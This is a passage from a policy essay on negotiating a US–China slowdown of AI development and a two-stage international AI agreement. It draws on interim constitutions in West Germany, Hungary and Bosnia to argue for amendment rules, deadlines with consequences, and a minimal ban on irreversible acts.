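Forethought's alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends adding chips. It argues that algorithms leak easily to secret projects, whereas governments can guard chips, and that extra computing power lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods. Forethought concedes that these advantages are real and isn't sure which approach is safer, but it would start with software because governments could add chips later more easily than they could destroy them. Forethought's approach looks better for a second stage, because parties still negotiating when the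 deal failed might have months left instead of days.

The same co-author cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7 per cent a year, or 13 per cent over a two-year second stage, 29 per cent over a five-year one and 45 per cent over one as long as Nepal's. The co-author puts the further risk from secret projects at around 20 per cent. Negotiators would therefore have good reason to hurry even during a long slowdown.

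A slowdown could also come too early. The co-author warns that a badly run pause could use up the political support for a better one, and would give up some years of delay in exchange for better use of the remaining time. Researchers might learn little about later systems during a halt that began before AI could help with safety research. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reply that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and that preventing a dangerous model's training is easier than controlling the model once it exists.

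### Rivalry with China, and opposition in Washington

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants tighter limits on China's access to chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Export controls may protect the American lead, but they make China less likely to join a slowdown.

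Lifland disagrees with Amodei mostly about how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, the United States might be able to slow down alone without losing much of its lead. If it takes many years, as Lifland believes, the lead is far too short and the United States needs China's agreement.

Forethought worries that Plan A would give China too much. In the scenario, the United States' share of the world's computing power falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent. China would also get the published algorithms. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China could win the race, which Forethought thinks would probably lead to a global dictatorship. It still considers this a smaller danger than the AI takeover that Plan A would make less likely.

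President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In November he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. Slowing development was not among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's stated aims for the talks with China, as reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

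Some opponents do not trust the people who would run a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down, and that rules for the largest companies would let those companies shape them and keep others out. A second stage has a similar problem, since whoever can lift the restrictions has a strong position in the negotiations. The draft agreement would give that power to an executive council whose members would initially be the United States and China.

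Support for a slowdown has grown nonetheless. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September proposal, although Google continued to release new models that autumn. Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The AI Futures Project estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A.

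### An agreement to make time for an agreement

Slowing AI development long enough for a second stage would itself require a difficult agreement, reached quickly. The lead that makes an American pause possible would last about six months, and governments would have to settle inspections, penalties and the division of computing power in that time. Two months after the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, they had not said publicly who would staff it.

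Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a longer slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Kokotajlo now favors a similar sequence, with American regulation first and an invitation to China afterwards. A short pause would give the two countries time to agree on a slowdown, which would give them time to reach the final settlement.

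Each step has to succeed before the time gained by the previous one runs out. The sequence is more plausible if negotiators prepare the slowdown agreement before the pause begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has already published a full draft text, and the AI Futures Project has published plans for verification. Engineers could build and test the inspection equipment now, without a treaty. The two governments may also find it easier to agree on preventing a loss of control, which both say they want to avoid, than on who should benefit from superintelligence.

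But the governments could not put off every question about power. China would have to accept a tenth of the computing power the United States has if the agreement froze each country's share, and the United States would have to give up most of its lead if the agreement let China catch up. Choosing between these options would settle part of what a second stage is supposed to decide. The governments would have only months to choose, and they would not yet have the advice from advanced AI that was the reason for waiting.

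## What should the first stage contain if there may be no second?

If a slowdown collapsed or the negotiators deadlocked, the interim terms would stay in force because nothing had replaced them. Interim terms also tend to survive when there is a second stage. Zulueta-Fülscher compared 21 interim constitutions with the texts that followed them and found that the form of the state (such as whether it was federal) and the system of government (such as presidential or parliamentary) rarely changed.

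Drafters were more willing to add institutions. Seven of the countries went from one legislative chamber to two, and six created a constitutional court or similar body, while only Rwanda abolished one.

Legal scholars call this persistence "constitutional stickiness". Changing an arrangement takes effort and agreement, and people tend to prefer what they already have. Provisions seem to stick more if they are detailed and have long been in force. Some of the similarity may arise because the same parties wrote both texts and wanted the same things. Either way, negotiators should expect the core of a first stage to last. In MacAskill's draft treaty, the nearest thing to a system of government is the division of votes, which gives the United States 52 per cent. A second stage might add inspectors or another voting body, but the smaller founders should judge that share as if it were permanent.

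### West Germany, 1949 to 1990

When the Western Allies asked for a West German constitution in 1948, the leaders of the states feared that writing one would deepen the country's division, according to the explainer *German Basic Law*. They called the text a Basic Law instead and meant it to last only until reunification. According to its preamble, the purpose was "to give a new order to political life for a transitional period", in the translation by the online archive German History in Documents and Images.

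The drafters nevertheless wrote a complete constitution, which opens with nineteen articles on basic rights. Amending it requires the approval of two-thirds of the members of both the Bundestag, which voters elect, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Article 79 bars amendments to some principles, including federalism, human dignity and democracy.

The drafters also provided two ways to reunify, as the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Our Constitution* explains. Under Article 23, other parts of Germany could join and accept the Basic Law. Under Article 146, the German people could adopt a new constitution. The East and West German governments chose Article 23 in a treaty of 31 August 1990, and two-thirds of each parliament approved it. Germany reunified on 3 October, less than eleven months after the Berlin Wall opened.

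East Germany could join West Germany more quickly because nobody had to negotiate a new constitution. But East Germans took on a text they had not helped to write, and Germans have never voted on it in a referendum. A country that wanted to join an AI project late would probably also have to accept the founders' terms or stay outside.

### Hungary, 1989 to 2011

In 1989 Hungary's Communist rulers and the opposition negotiated a new constitution at round-table talks. The old parliament enacted it that October as an amendment to the Stalinist constitution of 1949. Under its preamble, quoted in Hungarian Review's *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2014), it was to apply "until the country's new Constitution is adopted". The new text provided for free elections and a powerful constitutional court, but it kept the old amendment rule, which let two-thirds of the members of a single chamber change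 anything.

Zulueta-Fülscher left Hungary out of the count of 30 interim constitutions because its interim constitution became permanent. Arato and Miklósi, in *Constitution Making and Transitional Politics in Hungary*, think the best chance to replace it probably came in 1990, when the three parties that had driven the change of regime held an overwhelming majority in the first freely elected parliament. But the two largest were bitter rivals after a divisive campaign. They met in secret and agreed only on the changes they needed, such as reducing the number of laws that required a two-thirds vote.

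A coalition of Socialists and liberals tried again after winning more than 70 per cent of the seats in 1994. It could have passed a constitution alone, but it gave each of the six parliamentary parties four seats on the drafting committee and required five of the six to agree on each decision. If they could not agree on a clause, the 1989 wording would stand. The committee produced a draft, but it failed in parliament in 1996 because two right-wing parties and enough Socialists, including most government ministers, opposed it.

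They lost very little by rejecting the draft. The 1989 constitution would continue, nobody had set a timetable or penalties, and the public had taken no part in the drafting. Poland's interim arrangements included a presidency that the opposition had accepted as a concession to the Communists and that worked badly with parliament, so the Poles had a clear reason to finish a new constitution, and did so in 1997. Hungary's interim constitution worked well enough that few people felt a need to replace it. Halmai (2024), in *Rule of Law Backsliding and Memory Politics in Hungary*, reports that László Sólyom, the first president of the Constitutional Court, argued that the text and the court's rulings together made a new constitution unnecessary.

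Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010. A rule that parliament added in the 1990s required a four-fifths vote before it could start drafting a new constitution, but a two-thirds majority could repeal that rule, and Fidesz did so a month into its term (Mandiner, *Hungary is on the Verge of Tyranny*, 2013). Only the governing parties took part in writing the new constitution (Eurozine, *Towards an illiberal democracy*). Parliament passed it on 18 April 2011 by 262 votes to 44, and two opposition parties boycotted the vote (D&T, *New constitution passed*, 2011). According to Bánkuti's *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, the new order allowed Fidesz to place loyalists in long-term posts from which they could veto the decisions of later governments.

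The political theorist Andrew Arato believes that skipping the second step can easily doom a two-step process (Halmai 2018, *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary*). Halmai told Kipp (2026, *Constitutional Enthusiasm in Hungary*) that the failure to pass a new constitution in 1996 made it easy for Orbán to present his own as the product of the real democratic transition. But the 1996 draft did not fix the amendment rule, so even if parliament had passed it, Fidesz could probably have replaced it as it did the existing constitution, though perhaps with more public resistance.

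Hungary has now begun another two-step process. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won slightly more than half the vote and two-thirds of the seats. In June parliament amended the constitution to limit prime ministers to eight years in office, which in practice bars Orbán from returning, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). Magyar has promised a new constitution before the 2030 election and says voters must ratify it, as HotNews.ro's *Peter Magyar promite o nouă Constituție și o nouă lege electorală* (2026) reports. On 2 December he announced a bill setting out the procedure, according to Sputnik's *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026). Halmai wants the new constitution to prevent any single party or coalition from being able to rewrite it alone.

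### Why some interim periods went better than others

Eritrea and Libya also never got a final constitution in force, at least in the years documented here, but their interim periods went far worse than Germany's or Hungary's. The quality of the drafting process does not explain the difference. Eritreans consulted widely on a constitution that their government then ignored, whereas experts and civil servants prepared Germany's Basic Law.

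The interim texts in Germany and Hungary limited the people who governed under them. Governments had to win elections, left office when they lost, and faced courts that could strike down their laws. In Eritrea, nobody could make the government hold competitive elections or apply the constitution, so it could extend the interim period by doing nothing. In Libya, rival governments emerged after the interim declaration, and no court or army could bind them all.

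Germany and Hungary differed in how many independent groups had to agree to a constitutional change. Both required a two-thirds majority, but Germany required it in each of two chambers with different members, while in Hungary one party could win two-thirds of the only chamber with about half the vote. West Germany also had Allied troops on its territory and a fast-growing economy, and four countries are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Still, Fidesz openly used the amendment rule, so the rule's role in Hungary is not in doubt.

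### What to fix and what to leave open

Zulueta-Fülscher recommends a thin interim text when some groups are excluded from the negotiations, because its provisions may last. She also warns that too thin a text may not constrain the interim government or protect rights. In the set of 30, the thin texts were mostly decrees by presidents or soldiers, as in Egypt and Thailand, or documents drafted during wars, as in Afghanistan and Libya.

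An AI agreement could be detailed about limits on power and say little about how to divide the benefits. It could, for example, bar each founder from using the project's AI in its army or police unless six of the nine founders approve, and let inspectors from two other founders examine the system at any time. It could leave ownership of resources in space undecided and ban claims to them in the meantime. If no second stage followed, the founders would still have the rules that make abuse harder.

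### Amendments

Zulueta-Fülscher advises making interim constitutions fairly easy to amend, since circumstances change quickly and few people helped to write them. That is good advice if a second stage follows soon, but Hungary's experience suggests that easy amendment is dangerous when the interim text lasts for twenty years.

The founders could let a simple majority change technical schedules, such as the tests that identify a dangerous model, but require two-thirds of the votes and seven of the nine founders to change the limits on power. Without the seven-founder requirement, the United States might be able to change those limits alone by reaching two-thirds of the votes. The amendment rule itself would have the same protection, which Hungary's four-fifths rule lacked.

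A hard rule could also let three founders block a correction that everyone else thought urgent. Germany's drafters reduced this risk by protecting broad principles rather than detailed policies, and German parliaments have since amended the Basic Law dozens of times.

### A deadline with consequences

Hungary's drafters had no deadline, and Nepal's had one but no rule for what would happen if they missed it. An AI agreement needs both a deadline and such a rule. A calendar date alone may be a poor deadline, because AI could change a little or a great deal in a year.

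The treaty could give the drafters twelve months from the day an expert panel declares that the takeoff has begun, with one extension of three months if seven founders agree. Until a final text was in force, the project could not train a model with more than, say, three times the computing power used for its largest model as of the declaration, so the leader would need a settlement to keep growing. If the drafters missed the deadline, mediators would write a compromise text, and the founders would vote on it with a lower threshold than before.

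The treaty could also make the project's permission to use its newest model for AI research expire on the same date. That would be harder to verify, but it would cover progress from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not.

### A default that nobody prefers

In Hungary, the 1989 wording would stand if the committee disagreed. This rule helped the committee produce a draft, but it also left the members of parliament who voted against the draft with a constitution they could live with. If people are too comfortable with the default, they can lose their reason to agree on anything else.

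The earlier worked example shows the difficulty, with 80 units still to divide after the follower's position has collapsed.

| Default if there is no final agreement | Leader gets | Follower gets | Unused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side takes what it can | 65 | 10 | 5 | The leader refuses any deal worth less than 65 |
| The treaty divides everything | 45 | 35 | 0 | No deal is better for both, so the default becomes permanent |
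| The treaty divides part and holds back the rest | 35 | 30 | 15 | Both gain from a deal that divides the remaining 15 |

The founders could pay the project's profits above an agreed level into a fund that nobody could spend before a final settlement. The safeguards would continue in the meantime, so failing to settle would be expensive but not dangerous. The other founders would still need some way to enforce these terms against the leader, such as working kill switches.

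If negotiators already knew how to divide all 80 units well, they could adopt that division as the final settlement. Holding something back makes sense only if they expect to divide it better later. Holding back 15 units gives both sides a reason to finish, but those units would stay unused if they never agreed.

### If there is time for only one agreement

The parties might have a few months to reach a settlement, with a second stage unlikely or impossible. In that case, they could try to settle everything at once, forbid only irreversible acts, or negotiate a separate agreement on each issue.

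The best argument for one complete settlement is that the chance to make one may not return. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman warned in 1992, partly with Hungary in mind, that the possibility of adopting a new basic law fades as time passes. A complete settlement also lets weaker parties exchange their leverage for terms that apply immediately, instead of a promise the leader may break. Bosnia shows that a complete settlement can be reached quickly. Its 1995 peace agreement included a final constitution, which negotiators at an American air base agreed on in about three weeks. The war ended, and the constitution is still in force.

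Bosnia is also a good example of the danger of settling too much in the first stage. Its constitution reserves the three-member presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this discriminates against other citizens, but Bosnia's politicians have not changed it. Founders who fixed every country's voting share in three weeks might create a similar injustice, and whoever benefited from it could block the correction. Rivals who tried to settle everything might also run out of time and end up with no agreement.

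A minimal agreement would be much easier to finish, because governments would not have to agree on anyone's share of the benefits and could write most of the text before the takeoff. It could forbid the founders from claiming resources in space, disabling the kill switches, building AI that is loyal to one country or person, or putting an army under AI control. The strongest argument for stopping there is that people can correct almost any other mistake later. Such an agreement would resemble the part of the Basic Law that no majority may amend, which protects a few principles and leaves the rest to politics.

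But the leader could obey a ban on irreversible acts and still become dominant, since economic growth alone could take away most of the others' leverage. The ban could even stop the leader from sharing power, for example by publishing its model's weights, which is irreversible. The agreement would therefore have to list the forbidden acts, because a general ban would leave the parties arguing about what counts as irreversible.

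Separate agreements would let parties settle what they can and keep those results if other talks fail. Hungary's rival parties could not easily have agreed on a whole constitution in 1990, but they did agree on the presidency and on how many laws needed a two-thirds vote. Separate agreements can also have different members, so the countries that make chip equipment could agree on export rules while the nuclear powers discussed military AI. Several teams could negotiate at the same time if governments had enough qualified people.

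The main danger of this approach is that the leader would choose what to settle first. It might quickly agree to restrict other countries' AI projects and then stall on sharing the benefits of its own. The Hungarian pact had a milder version of this problem, since the two parties left in place an electoral law that gave large parties a far larger share of seats than of votes. Separate talks also make trades harder, such as stronger inspections in return for a larger share of the profits. Negotiators could recover some of those trades by linking agreements in pairs, so that limits on rival projects took effect only when profit-sharing did.

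If the window is only a few months, the minimal agreement seems the safest place to start, because negotiators could plausibly finish it with very little preparation. It should at least set an expiry date for the leader's permission to use its newest models, so that the leader couldn't prolong the interim arrangement by refusing to talk. A complete settlement would be more realistic if governments already had a full draft, as the great powers did before the San Francisco conference. They could then sign the minimal agreement on the first day and use the rest of the window to negotiate the full text.
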